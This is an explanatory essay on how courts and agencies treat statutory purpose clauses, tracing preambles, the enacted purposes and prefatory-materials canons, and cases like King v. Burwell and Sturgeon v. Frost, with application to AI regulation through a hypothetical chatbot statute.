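# Purpose clauses in law and the reach of AI regulation and deployment

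## What a purpose clause is and how it enters a dispute over scope

A purpose clause is a provision that states the aims of a law. It usually appears near the beginning of the statute, under a heading such as "Purpose" or "Policy", and applies to the whole statute. The US Congress put one in the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which aims to provide a "clear and comprehensive national mandate" for ending discrimination against people with disabilities. Article 1 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 also contains one, whose aims include a better-functioning internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights (SpringLex, *Artificial intelligence act*, 2024).

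The rest of a statute consists mostly of operative provisions, which grant powers, impose duties, forbid conduct or define terms. In the disabilities act, one forbids employers to discriminate against a "qualified individual", and another defines that individual as someone able to do the essential work of a job the person "holds or desires". A regulator's enabling statute is one that creates the regulator or gives it its powers.

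A scope dispute is a disagreement over whether a law or a power covers a given technology, actor or use. The Americans with Disabilities Act produced one in 2025. Karyn Stanley, a Florida firefighter with Parkinson's disease, retired after about twenty years of service and received health insurance for a shorter period than colleagues who had served twenty-five. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *Stanley v. City of Sanford* (2025) recounts that the US Supreme Court ruled against her. Justice Gorsuch, for the majority, relied on the present tense of "holds or desires", since a retiree neither holds nor desires a job. He declined to look beyond text and precedent. Justice Jackson, in dissent, argued that the law's history and goals confirmed that it protects retirees' benefits. Congress had stated a very broad aim but written a narrower definition, and the justices disagreed about how much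 the aim should affect how they read the definition.

### Preambles, findings, recitals and legislative history

Several other kinds of text explain why a law exists, and courts do not treat them all alike. In US federal law, the dividing line is the enacting clause, which begins "Be it enacted by the Senate and House of Representatives". Stack (2019), in *The Enacted Purposes Canon*, uses "enacted purpose" only for statements that come after that clause and so form part of the law. Commonwealth lawyers call such a statement an objects clause. A preamble comes before the enacting clause, traditionally in paragraphs beginning "whereas", though its wording can be identical to that of an enacted purpose.

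A finding is a statement of fact that lawmakers accepted as a reason to act, such as that a certain kind of injury has become more common. A purpose is what they hope to do about it. Congress often puts both in one section, which makes purpose clauses hard to count. Stack cites a study by Jarrod Shobe, another legal scholar, who found purpose provisions in about 8 percent of the federal laws that Congress passed from 1985 through 2011. Stack's own earlier estimate, for a shorter period, was 13 percent, perhaps because he included sections headed "policy". These provisions are more common in long statutes. Nearly two thirds of the laws over twenty pages in Shobe's data contained findings, purposes or both.

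EU laws have recitals, numbered statements of reasons placed before the articles. The AI Act states its purpose in both its recitals and Article 1. Recitals are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's page on the 2026 amendments to the Act.

Legislative history is the record of how a law was made, including committee reports, floor debates and transcripts of hearings. A committee report may describe a law's aims in more detail than any purpose clause, but the legislature did not enact the report.

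### From preamble to enacted purpose

The preamble became important in sixteenth-century England. Medieval statutes had mostly been short, narrow orders answering particular complaints. *The Misunderstood History of Interpretation in England* (Green, 2024) describes how Tudor parliaments began to pass general rules for the whole realm and added preambles, provisos and exceptions so that no one would misapply the rules.

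Courts of the period read a statute in light of its "mischief", the problem that had prompted it, and its "equity", which allowed a judge to extend or narrow the words so that like cases were decided alike. The law reporter Edmund Plowden compared a law to a nut, whose letter is the shell and whose sense is the kernel. This approach gave judges a good deal of freedom, which drafters had reason to worry about. They responded by writing Parliament's reasons into the preamble, which the judge James Dyer called "a key to open the minds of the makers of the Act" in 1572.

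Green warns against reading Dyer's key as a modern search for what legislators intended. He argues that before the nineteenth century everyone recognised legislative intent as a fiction, a respectable way to justify the reading a judge thought best. If he is right, the key had less to do with what members of Parliament thought than with holding judges to a public text.

In the eighteenth century, English drafters wrote more specific provisions and needed preambles less, while courts began to separate the "descriptive" part of a statute, including the preamble, from the "operative" part and gave the descriptive part less weight. American judges also came to give preambles less weight. In the 1820s, a Maryland court in *Mayor of Baltimore v. Moore & Johnson* still called the preamble a key to the makers' minds, but added that it could not restrain a statute's general words.

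The standard American statement comes from an 1889 case about railroad taxes. In 1882 Mississippi chartered a company to build lines through the river basins in the west of the state. In the charter's preamble, the legislature called the work "of great public importance" and deserving of "legislative sanction and liberality". Section 8 exempted the company from tax for twenty years "from the completion of said railroad to the Mississippi River", but no later than twenty-five years after the charter's approval. Before the line reached the river, the state assessed about $58,000 in taxes on the stretches already running. The company sued, arguing that the exemption also covered the years before completion, and cited the preamble in support.

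The company lost *Yazoo and Mississippi Valley Railroad Company v. Thomas* in the U.S. Supreme Court. Chief Justice Fuller wrote that a preamble "is no part of the act, and cannot enlarge or confer powers", and that it cannot control the act's words unless they are doubtful or ambiguous. Ambiguity would have allowed the company to rely on the preamble, but it would also have defeated the company's claim, because courts of the time granted a tax exemption only where the legislature had been clear. Fuller added that the preamble's language about liberality might equally explain the company's very wide powers to build and operate. A court that knows why a legislature passed a law often still cannot tell which provision was meant to achieve that purpose.

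*Yazoo* is a weaker precedent against modern purpose clauses than its language suggests. Fuller gave the preamble no effect because, he said, it was outside the act, a reason that does not apply to a purpose section. Section 8 of the act also began with a statement that the exemption was meant to encourage investment. Fuller gave that statement no effect either, but on the narrower ground that courts resolve doubtful tax exemptions in favour of the public.

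Over the following decades Congress moved its statements of aims into the body of its laws. Stack finds that enacted purposes became more frequent from the start of the twentieth century and multiplied in the large regulatory statutes passed in the decades after the Second World War. The Supreme Court treated them differently from preambles. In a 1931 case about a dam, it rejected the suggestion that an act's recital of purposes did not bind the courts. Stack builds on such cases to argue for an "enacted purposes canon", a rule that courts may not read a statute in a way that defeats its stated purposes.

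### Textualism and purposivism

How much weight a judge gives any of this depends partly on the judge's general approach to statutes. Textualists look for a statute's meaning in its enacted words, read in context. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a guide written for Congress, describes them as asking what a reasonable English speaker would convey with the disputed words. Their main argument is that a bill passes because people with different goals agreed on a wording, so a judge who reasons from one goal may undo what the others obtained in exchange for their votes. Textualists do consider purpose, within limits. Justice Scalia, the best-known textualist, held that judges must gather purpose from the text, define it precisely, and never use it to contradict or supplement the words, except to correct an obvious drafting slip.

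Purposivists interpret a statute by asking what problem the legislature was trying to solve and which reading would help solve it. Brannon illustrates the approach with a 2006 case about a law that let parents who had won a special-education suit recover "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". The majority held that the parents could not also recover what they had paid an expert, because the text mentions attorneys but not experts. Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have allowed the claim. He conceded that his reading was linguistically less natural, but thought it closer to what Congress had wanted, given the legislative history and the law's aim of guaranteeing disabled children a good public education. Critics object that purposivism gives judges enough room to find whatever purpose supports the result they want.

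Textualism dominates the US Supreme Court today, but the justices still sometimes reason from a statute's purpose. *Are We All Textualists Now?* (Kovner 2026), a lecture by a federal judge who once clerked for Scalia, discusses three recent cases in which they did so and called it "context" or "history". In one of them, *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Court narrowed an obstruction law that prosecutors had used against people who breached the Capitol, partly because Congress had passed it in response to document shredding in the Enron scandal. Three cases cannot show how common such reasoning is, but they do show that justices usually classed as conservative use it, as do those classed as liberal.

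A purpose clause is relevant to purposivists because it states an aim, and to textualists because the legislature voted for it.

### Old words and new things

Lawmakers choose their words before they know every case the words will have to cover. Law teachers have long illustrated this with an imaginary rule, "No vehicles in the park". The rule plainly keeps out a minivan. Brannon lists harder cases, including a golf cart, a drone, an ambulance on call and a Second World War truck that the city wants to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. Whoever wrote the rule may never have imagined a drone. If so, they had no intention about drones that could settle whether the rule covers them.

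Legislatures often write laws in general terms so that they will reach cases legislators cannot foresee. This helps regulators keep up, but it also gives makers of new products room to argue over whether a law covers them. The Gun Control Act of 1968, for example, regulates firearms. Decades later, companies began selling kits of parts that buyers could finish at home, and the federal firearms agency issued a rule treating certain kits as firearms. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Round Up* (2025), a law firm's digest, records that the Supreme Court was asked whether such a kit is a "firearm" under the Act. In March 2025 the Court sided with the agency. Justice Gorsuch, whose opinion Popkin (2025) excerpts for law students, noted "profound changes in how guns are made and sold". Police had linked about 1,600 untraceable guns to crimes in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. These changes explained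 why the dispute arose, but he rested the result on the Act's text, context and structure.

A purpose clause is an obvious place to look when the operative words don't settle a question of scope, because aims tend to become outdated more slowly than lists of things. But any aim can be stated more narrowly or more broadly. Smith (2019), in *What is Statutory Purpose?*, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Jeffrey Goldsworthy: a constitution fixes judges' salaries in order to make judges independent, in order to make their decisions impartial, in order to secure justice, in order to promote human dignity. Smith argues that calling purpose the more general kind of intention does not settle which of these aims is the purpose. Lawmakers who write a purpose clause at least indicate a level of generality, though they may do so badly or indicate several.

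### Two other legal uses of the word "purpose"

Technology law uses "purpose" in two further senses, which have little to do with why a legislature acted. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars later uses incompatible with them. Here the organisation collecting the data sets the purpose, as when a clinic takes phone numbers to confirm appointments.

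The EU AI Act also regulates systems by their "intended purpose", meaning the use intended by the provider, the company that supplies the system. Luca Bertuzzi, in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, traces the idea to product safety law, where it works well enough for a product with one job. It fits a general-purpose chatbot badly. Suppose a provider's terms forbid using its chatbot to screen job applicants, and an employee at a firm does so anyway. Lawyers Bertuzzi interviewed feared that the firm could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow, possibly without knowing it.

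The easiest way to distinguish these senses of "purpose" is to ask whose purpose it is. A company can change a system's intended purpose by rewriting its documentation, but only the legislature can change a purpose clause.

### A model statute

An invented statute makes the problem easier to see. Suppose a legislature passes an Automated Products Act with these two sections:

> **Section 1.** The purpose of this Act is to reduce physical injury caused by automated products.
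>
> **Section 2.** The Authority may set safety standards for automated products.

Some years later a company sells a companion chatbot, a program people talk to as they would a friend. Doctors report that heavy use worsens depression in some users. The Authority drafts a standard to limit the length of conversations, and the company sues. May the Authority regulate the chatbot?

The company will cite section 1, which refers to "physical injury", and argue that most people don't use that phrase to mean depression. It will add that lawmakers could have said so if they had wanted a regulator for mental health. The Authority will reply that section 2 does not contain the word "physical", that "safety" can include safety from psychological harm, and that nothing in section 1 makes physical injury the *only* concern. It may add that severe depression can end in self-harm, which is a physical injury,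 so the standard also serves section 1. The company will then ask what limits that reasoning, since many products affect people's moods.

Section 1 helps the Authority on another question, which is whether software is a "product" at all. Someone with the stated aim of reducing injuries has little reason to care whether a machine or a program causes them. The same clause can therefore widen one word of section 2 and narrow another.

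The position of section 1 also matters. If it were in a preamble, under *Yazoo* a court would consult it only if "safety" or "products" were doubtful. If it were in a committee report instead, many textualist judges would decline to consider it. If it were deleted, the company would lose its best argument. As the statute stands, both sections are law, and whether the statute covers the chatbot depends on how much weight section 1 carries when a court reads section 2. Lawyers and judges hold three main views about that.

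## The view that stated purposes bind courts and agencies

Some lawyers hold that a purpose clause is law as much as any other section of a statute. Both houses of Congress vote on it and the president signs it, so a judge has no more right to ignore it than to ignore a definition. Stack gives this view its fullest defence. Under his enacted purposes canon, a court must reject any reading that would negate a stated purpose, whether by contradicting it or by making it likely to fail in practice. If a provision has three plausible readings and one would defeat the stated purpose, the court discards that one and uses other tools to choose between the other two. The canon does not require it to choose the one that serves the purpose best. The purpose clause therefore helps determine which readings are permissible, whereas under the rival prefatory-materials canon, formulated by Justice Scalia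 and the legal writer Bryan Garner, it only helps a court choose among permissible readings.

### A rule that states its own reason

Stack starts from an example by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A sign in one railway station forbids sleeping. A sign in another forbids sleeping and adds that the aim is to stop people from using the station as a hotel or a home. A commuter who dozes off between trains breaks the first rule but not the second, because she is not using the station as either. Schauer concludes that the signs state different rules. Stack argues that, in the same way, a court that reads a provision without its enacted purpose applies a different rule from the one Congress enacted.

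The example avoids an old dispute between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. Fuller thought nobody can understand a rule without understanding its purpose. Hart thought rules have some core meanings that a reader can understand without knowing the purpose, and most scholars now think he had the stronger argument. Schauer's point holds either way, because the sign states its purpose.

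A statute is more complicated than a sign because one purpose clause may introduce hundreds of sections, and its drafters may not have considered how it bears on each one. Stack answers that the test is whether the legislature enacted the purpose and the provision together. Suppose a city passes one law calling for fewer disturbances to pedestrians and a separate law banning vehicles from a park. The statement about pedestrians does not qualify the ban. If the city had put both in a single law, a reader would have to interpret them together.

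The station example supports a stricter rule than the canon. Waking the commuter would not help keep the station from being used as a hotel, but it would not defeat that purpose either. Schauer's reader therefore rejects applications that fail to serve the purpose, while a court following the canon rejects only readings that defeat it. Stack describes both as a check for consistency and does not distinguish them. The difference matters when an agency uses a power for an aim that the statute does not mention.

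### Common ground and public interests

Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote the classic version of the textualists' argument from legislative compromise. A legislature that wants Goal X usually chooses a Rule Y to reach it. Y shows how much the legislature valued X and where it wanted to stop. A town that wants safer roads and sets a speed limit of thirty has decided against twenty, and a judge who enforces twenty for the sake of safety overrides that decision.

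Stack thinks this argument works against purposes that judges infer but not against those that legislatures enact. Once a legislature has enacted a purpose, that purpose is part of the text that textualists promise to follow. Purposivists should agree for their own reasons. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, whose teaching materials shaped American thinking about statutes from the 1940s, told courts to accept a formally enacted purpose where it bore on the question, and to infer one only where it did not.

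Enacting a goal answers part of Easterbrook's objection, because it makes the goal law, but it doesn't settle how far to pursue it. The canon survives because it only rules out readings that would defeat the goal, and a speed limit of thirty is slow enough not to defeat the goal of safer roads. A canon that required courts to advance the goal as far as the words allow would be open to the objection.

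Both purposivist and textualist justices have relied on enacted purposes. Justice Stevens did so in *Merrill Lynch v. Dabit* (2006), and Justice Scalia, a textualist, did so in a 2015 case about Alabama's diesel tax. A federal statute forbade taxes that discriminate against railroads, and the Court had to decide whom to compare the railroads with. Scalia chose trucking companies because Congress had declared a policy of restoring the railroads' finances and fostering competition between forms of transport. The statute left the comparison open, so he could use the purpose without overriding the text.

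Lawyers sometimes resist a purpose clause by citing the maxim that the specific governs the general. Nearly every provision is more specific than the purpose clause, so the maxim, taken literally, would make such clauses useless. Stack replies that the maxim settles conflicts between operative provisions, such as a general power to seize goods and a narrower power that comes with procedures. A purpose clause neither permits nor forbids anything, so it can't conflict with a provision in that way. He concedes that courts have sometimes used the maxim against purpose clauses.

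The canon may also favour public interests over private ones. The law professor Jonathan Macey observed that even a bill written for a narrow interest group usually comes with a stated public purpose, which makes it easier for legislators to support. If courts interpret the statute to serve that purpose, the group gets less than it lobbied for. Susan Rose-Ackerman, a law and economics scholar, would have courts refuse to enforce provisions that contradict a statute's stated purposes. Stack does not go that far, since his canon rules out certain readings but leaves every provision in force.

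How well this works depends on what legislators write. In *Dabit*, the stated purpose was to stop investors from using state courts to get around new federal limits on securities class actions. People who disagree about such suits will disagree about whether that purpose served the public or the companies being sued, but courts applying the canon would protect it either way.

### The whole act and the complete list

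In *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes*, Shobe bases a similar position on the whole-act rule, under which courts read a statute as a whole and give effect to every clause. A purpose section is one of those clauses, yet the Supreme Court has called enacted findings and purposes "irrelevant" when the operative text is unambiguous. Shobe objects that a judge cannot know whether one provision is unambiguous before reading the others. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park may seem to cover an electric wheelchair until the reader learns that the ban exists to keep the park quiet.

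He also accepts Hart and Sacks's limit that purpose cannot give words a meaning they "will not bear". A good reading has to fit both the purposes and the provisions, and where no reading does, the whole-act rule does not resolve the conflict.

In a 2013 article that Stack quotes, law professor David Driesen argues that courts should generally treat explicit statements of purpose as "a complete catalogue of the statute's goals". He reasons that legislators' broad statements of aim are more likely than their detailed provisions to reflect their own values and the public's. Driesen's approach goes further than the enacted purposes canon, which only protects the listed aims, because it would also stop judges from reading a statute in light of an unlisted aim, such as saving money.

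Binding courts to a law's stated purposes would remove much of their freedom, but it assumes that legislators write down everything they want. Legislators often limit a law for reasons, such as cost, that they leave out of the purpose clause. A judge who treats the clause as complete may misread the law's exceptions, which exist because some legislators wanted something else.

### What the clauses ruled out in three cases

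Stack takes the canon's wording from the U.S. Supreme Court's *King v. Burwell* (2015), a dispute over the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Act combined three reforms. Insurers had to accept all applicants and could not charge sick people more. Most people had to have insurance or pay the tax authority. People with incomes from one to four times the federal poverty line could get tax credits to help pay for insurance. Each state could set up an "Exchange", a marketplace for insurance plans, and the federal government would set one up where a state did not.

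The section on tax credits referred to insurance bought through "an Exchange established by the State". Thirty-four states had left the federal government to set up their exchanges. Four people in Virginia, one of those states, did not want to buy insurance and argued that nobody there could receive credits. Without credits, insurance would have cost them more than 8 percent of their income, and the Act excused people in that position from buying it.

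Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, rejected the challengers' reading and wrote that courts "cannot interpret federal statutes to negate their own stated purposes". Congress had stated in the Act that, without a duty to hold insurance, many people "would wait to purchase health insurance until they needed care". Insurers with mostly sick customers raise their prices, more healthy people leave, and prices rise again. This happened in Washington state after it required insurers to accept everyone in 1993. Premiums rose 78 percent over the next three years, and by 1999 seventeen of the state's nineteen private insurers had left the market. Roberts thought the challengers' reading would probably cause the same "death spiral" in states with a federal exchange.

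The stated purposes thus helped to rule out what many readers would consider the most natural meaning of the phrase. Roberts called the challengers' plain-meaning arguments strong. But the Court had already decided that the phrase was ambiguous, so it was not using purpose to override clear words. It found the ambiguity because other operative provisions made little sense on the challengers' reading. Federal exchanges, for example, would have had no "qualified individuals" to serve. The statements Roberts quoted were also findings, which Stack counts as declarations of purpose because of their content. Public Citizen's *Key paragraph of Chief Justice Roberts’ opinion in King v. Burwell* reproduces the end of the opinion, where he asks for a reading consistent with improving insurance markets "if at all possible" and finds that the section "can fairly be read" that way.

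Critics think Roberts went further than that. Blumstein argues in *Mistaken Paradigms and Interpreting Dreams* that the Court disregarded the Act's operative language. In dissent, Scalia repeated his rule that judges must gather purpose from the text. Shobe finds this curious, since much of the purpose Roberts relied on was in the Act's text.

*TVA v. Hill* (1978) concerned the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which forbids federal agencies to carry out projects that would jeopardise an endangered species. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, had nearly finished a dam that threatened the snail darter, a small fish. It argued that the Act did not apply to projects already well under way when Congress passed it. Congress had continued to fund the dam, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused to read an exception for such projects into the Act. As Stack interprets the case, the Act's stated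 purpose of conserving the ecosystems of endangered species ruled the exception out.

The clause supported that result, but the Court could probably have reached it from the operative provision alone, which it found plain and without an exception for unfinished projects. It concluded from the legislative history that Congress meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost." Congress had also instructed agencies in that provision to use their powers to further the Act's purposes, which tied the provision to the purpose clause more closely than a purpose clause does by itself. Later in 1978, Congress amended the Act to allow exemptions.

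*Johnson v. Robison* (1974) shows the risk of relying on one stated purpose and ignoring the others. A conscientious objector who had done civilian work in place of military service sought the education benefits that a 1966 law gave to veterans of active duty. He cited the law's stated purpose of extending higher education to deserving young people who could not otherwise afford it. The Court pointed to the law's other stated purposes, which included making military service more attractive and helping people whose careers active duty had interrupted. Taken together, the purposes ruled out treating the law as a general scholarship scheme.

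Stack presents *Robison* as a case about interpretation, but the law already limited the benefits to active service, and Robison mainly argued that this limit was unconstitutional. The Court used the stated purposes to show that Congress had a reasonable basis for the limit. The case is good evidence that judges accept a legislature's own account of its aims, but weaker evidence that stated purposes can change an operative provision's meaning.

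### How Congress writes purpose clauses

It would be odd to hold courts to purpose clauses if legislators ignored them, so Shobe studied how Congress uses them. He read through volumes of the Statutes at Large, the official record of federal laws as Congress passed them. He then searched the volumes for 1985 to 2011 for "finding" and "purpose" and discarded irrelevant results. He left out earlier volumes partly because software reads the scans poorly.

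| Length of law | Laws passed | With findings, purposes or both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 pages | 5,929 | 935 | 16% |
| 20 pages or more | 751 | 476 | 63% |
| All | 6,680 | 1,411 | 21% |

The row for shorter laws is the difference between the other two. Shobe's yearly figures for purposes alone add up to 760 laws, or 11 percent of the total, which is higher than the 8 percent Stack cites from the same study. Long laws are the most likely to end up in court, so judges will encounter these provisions more often than the overall share suggests.

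Nonpartisan lawyers in the Offices of Legislative Counsel draft most operative text for members. Under the House office's manual, they should discourage members from including findings and purposes, and ask those who insist to supply their own draft. Shobe infers that political staff write nearly all of these provisions. These staff answer directly to elected members and write in plain language near the front of the bill, so he suggests that members are more likely to read this part than any other. He did not interview anyone to check. He notes that the provisions often serve as a kind of press release, which might lead staff to choose aims for how they sound.

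There is better evidence that Congress cares about the wording. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), people with poor but correctable eyesight claimed protection under the Americans with Disabilities Act after the airline refused to hire them as pilots. The Court ruled for the airline, relying mainly on Congress's finding that "some 43,000,000 Americans" had disabilities. The number would have been far larger if Congress had meant to include everyone who wears glasses. In 2008 Congress passed amendments whose stated purposes included rejecting the Court's interpretation. It also changed one of the Act's original findings and deleted another, which suggests that legislators thought the findings mattered.

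### How often courts use them

Shobe also looked for cases in which courts had used findings or purposes to interpret a statute. He found surprisingly few, far fewer than the cases that used legislative history. When the Supreme Court did cite an enacted purpose, it most often cited a committee report alongside it, as though the two had equal standing. Scalia complained in 2010 that his colleagues had relied on the legislative history for a purpose that Congress had written into the statute.

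Sometimes the Court overlooked the clause. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets people sue federal agencies for "actual damages" from mishandled personal records. In *Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper* (2012), the majority found the phrase ambiguous and held that it did not cover emotional distress. The majority did not mention the Act's stated purpose of making agencies liable for "any damages" from wilful violations, though the dissent did.

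Judges and lawyers may overlook purpose clauses partly because of how officials publish federal law. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, in the House of Representatives, sorts new laws by subject into the US Code, which most lawyers consult instead of the Statutes at Large. According to Shobe, the office most commonly puts findings and purposes into notes beneath the Code's sections, where they resemble editors' comments, and it omits some altogether. The clause that the majority overlooked in *Cooper* was in such a note. Shobe gives no count, and Stack found over a thousand Code headings containing the word "purpose", so many clauses are in the main text. A clause in a note has the same legal force as one in a numbered section, but a lawyer has to know to look for it.

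Stack, by contrast, writes that the Supreme Court has relied on enacted purposes scores of times over almost a century. He adopts a test under which a principle counts as a canon if the Court has cited it seven to ten times since 1970, over a long period, and with support from justices of different outlooks. The two accounts are compatible, because scores of cases are enough to pass that test but few compared with the thousand or more purpose provisions in federal law and the number of statutory disputes that courts decide. Neither scholar took a random sample of cases, so their work does not show how often courts use a relevant clause when there is one.

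Judges may rely on a stated purpose, sometimes heavily, but past practice does not show that they feel bound to. The Court has repeatedly passed over relevant clauses without explaining why. The claim that stated purposes are binding therefore has to rest on the argument that purpose clauses are enacted text. That argument is stronger than the evidence from practice, but accepting it would require courts to change their habits.

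### What follows for agencies

An agency can do only what its statutes allow. If courts must reject readings that defeat a stated purpose, an agency that acts on such a reading acts unlawfully, even if the operative words alone would permit the action. In 2019, the *Chevron* doctrine still required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Stack argued that year that a reading at odds with the stated purposes should not qualify for that deference. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Stack had expected the canon to apply under that kind of review too, because a court interpreting a statute has to read the purpose clause along with the rest.

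Purpose clauses constrain agencies most when a president's policies conflict with the statutes the agencies administer, which is why Stack sees the clauses as a way to entrench a policy. He cites a 1983 decision in which the Supreme Court set aside the repeal of a rule requiring air bags or automatic seat belts in cars, partly because the repeal conflicted with the statute's basic purpose of promoting car safety. An agency need not pursue a stated purpose as far as it can, and it can choose its means. It can usually defend a modest relaxation of its rules, but abolishing a rule that served the purpose is harder to defend. An agency that wants to regulate under a statute whose stated aim is less regulation faces the same constraint.

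A purpose clause can also support an agency's rule. In 1995 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treated serious damage to habitat as "harm" to an endangered species. Landowners and logging companies had challenged the rule, but the Court relied in part on Congress's stated aim of conserving ecosystems.

Stated purposes constrain courts and agencies less when they conflict. In 2006 Scalia, writing for four justices, read "waters" in the Clean Water Act narrowly, citing the Act's stated policy of preserving the states' primary responsibility for preventing pollution. But the Act also states the objective of restoring the nation's waters, which favours a broad reading. Courts get little help from a canon against defeating stated purposes when each reading serves one purpose at the expense of another.

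In the model statute, the canon would allow a limit on the length of chatbot conversations, because such a limit does not cause physical injuries and so does not negate section 1. A standard that let manufacturers remove the guards from machines to lower their prices would fail that test. Schauer's reasoning gives the Authority less room, because it turns section 2 into a power to set safety standards *for the purpose of reducing physical injury*. Driesen would also argue that protecting mental health is not among the Act's stated goals and that neither the Authority nor a court may add it. On either argument, the Authority would need evidence that shorter conversations prevent self-harm or some other bodily injury, and evidence about users' moods would not be enough.

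## The view that operative text decides and purposes only break ties

Textualists can accept that a purpose clause is enacted law and still give it a small role. They build on Easterbrook's point that the operative provisions show how far the legislature wanted to pursue its purpose. They argue that a judge who adjusts those provisions to suit the purpose reopens a question the legislature had settled.

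### Compromises about means

The best-known statement of the argument comes from *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987). A federal law imposed at least two extra years in prison on anyone who committed a felony while on bail. An older law let judges suspend prison sentences and order probation instead, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether they could still suspend the extra term. Forbidding this would have done more to deter crime by people on bail, but the Court allowed it because Congress had left the older power in place and "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs". The Court reasoned that deciding which other values to give up for an aim is the core of a legislator's job, so judges can't assume that whatever furthers a statute's main aim must be the law.

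A unanimous Court made the same point in *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023). Kate and David Bartenwerfer sold a house after David hid its defects, and the buyer won more than $200,000 from the couple. Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but not debts for money "obtained by" fraud. Kate, who had not known about the fraud, argued that holding her to the debt conflicted with bankruptcy law's policy of giving debtors a fresh start. Justice Barrett answered that if a fresh start were all that mattered, the section listing exceptions would not exist. Knowing the law's general aim is therefore not enough to tell where Congress chose to favour creditors instead.

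Legislators can bargain only if courts respect such limits. Suppose a senator from a farming state will vote for a clean-water bill only if it exempts farms under 500 acres. Its supporters agree to the exemption, and the bill passes. If a court later applies the law to a 450-acre farm because its runoff pollutes a river, the senator has lost what she traded her vote for. Manning (2006), in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*, argues that only detailed wording lets legislators set meaningful limits on a compromise, and that judges make those limits unreliable when they make a law more coherent with its overall purpose. In an earlier article that Brannon quotes, he wrote that bills "are likely to look awkward" because the legislative process has many twists and turns. To a textualist, a judge should not correct an odd cut-off at 500 acres, because it may reflect a bargain.

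No textualist favours reading words in isolation, as Nelson (2005) points out. Textualists and purposivists both use context, but textualists put dictionaries and conventions of grammar first, while purposivists put the law's policy first. Kovner quotes Manning's examples of the evidence purposivists prefer, which include how well a reading fits the policy in a statute's preamble, title or structure. A textualist can therefore use a purpose clause to work out what a word means, but not what a sensible policy would have been.

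Legislators also bargain over whether to write a precise rule, such as a speed limit of thirty, or a looser standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Macleod (2024), in *Standard Textualism*, recounts Scalia's view that a judge must not try to "improve" a statute by choosing whichever form would best achieve Congress's aims. In a reply to Manning, Nelson likewise associates textualism with taking the legislature's apparent choice "at face value". This argument can favour regulators, because a textualist has no more reason to narrow a broadly worded power to fit a modest stated aim than to widen a narrow power to fit an ambitious one.

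### The prefatory-materials canon

Scalia and Garner turned this view into a rule about purpose clauses. In the passage Stack quotes, "[a] preamble, purpose clause, or recital is a permissible indicator of meaning", but it "can suggest only which permissible meanings of the enactment should be preferred". A judge first works out what the operative words can mean and uses the purpose clause only if they can mean more than one thing. The rule treats enacted purpose clauses and unenacted preambles alike. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to the opening words of the Second Amendment in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008).

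The prefatory-materials canon can produce different results from the enacted purposes canon, under which courts reject readings that defeat a stated purpose. Suppose a city law forbids vehicles in a park to preserve peace and quiet. A generator in the park jams and blares day and night, and workers need a van to remove it. A van is plainly a vehicle, so under the prefatory-materials canon the ban applies until the city amends it. Under the enacted purposes canon, a judge would have reason to reject that reading because it would keep the park noisy.

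Suppose teenagers bring skateboards to the park. It is unclear whether a skateboard is a vehicle, so Scalia and Garner's rule lets the judge break the tie by noting that skateboards are loud. Stack's canon would not settle the question, because a few skateboards would disturb the park's peace without destroying it. The textualist rule gives a purpose clause less force than Stack's canon does when the words are clear, but sometimes more when they are unclear.

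Scalia and Garner also doubted that legislators care much about these clauses. They found it hard to imagine one who liked every operative provision of a bill but voted against it because of its statement of purpose. Stack replies that they assume what they need to prove, and he points to cases in which members amended the statements. During work on the Endangered Species Act, Representative Breaux asked a House committee to add language about encouraging states to develop conservation programmes. The committee agreed, and Congress enacted a similar statement. A stated aim of insuring workers against the failure of their pension plans disappeared from the House version of the bill that became the 1974 pensions law, and later returned in shorter form. Some members evidently cared about the wording, but neither example shows that anyone would have given up an operative provision for it, which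 is closer to what Scalia and Garner doubted.

### A hovercraft in Alaska

The clearest modern application of their rule is the Supreme Court's *Sturgeon v. Frost* (2019). John Sturgeon hunted moose along Alaska's Nation River for about forty years and travelled there by hovercraft. Part of his route ran through a national preserve. Rangers told him National Park Service rules forbid hovercraft on navigable waters inside park boundaries, regardless of who owns the waters, and he sued.

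He would have lost in any other state, but in 1980 Congress had passed a conservation law with special terms for Alaska. It set aside 104 million acres of federal land and drew park boundaries along natural features, so the boundaries also enclosed more than 18 million acres belonging to the state, Alaska Native corporations and private owners. Under section 103(c), "only" public lands within the boundaries count as part of a park, and other land is exempt from regulations "applicable solely to public lands". The Act defines "land" to include water. The Nation River is not public land, because nobody can own running water and Alaska owns the riverbed.

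The Park Service's last argument was that the Act's purposes showed Congress had let it keep regulating navigable waters. The Act's opening section lists the protection of rivers among its aims, and the provisions creating particular parks mention named rivers. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that statements of purpose by their nature "cannot override [a statute's] operative language", quoting Scalia and Garner's book. The Act defined "land" to include water, so the Service could not regulate the river as parkland, just as it could not regulate a private farm inside the boundary. A federal appeals court had already refused, in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), to treat statements of policy as a source of regulatory power.

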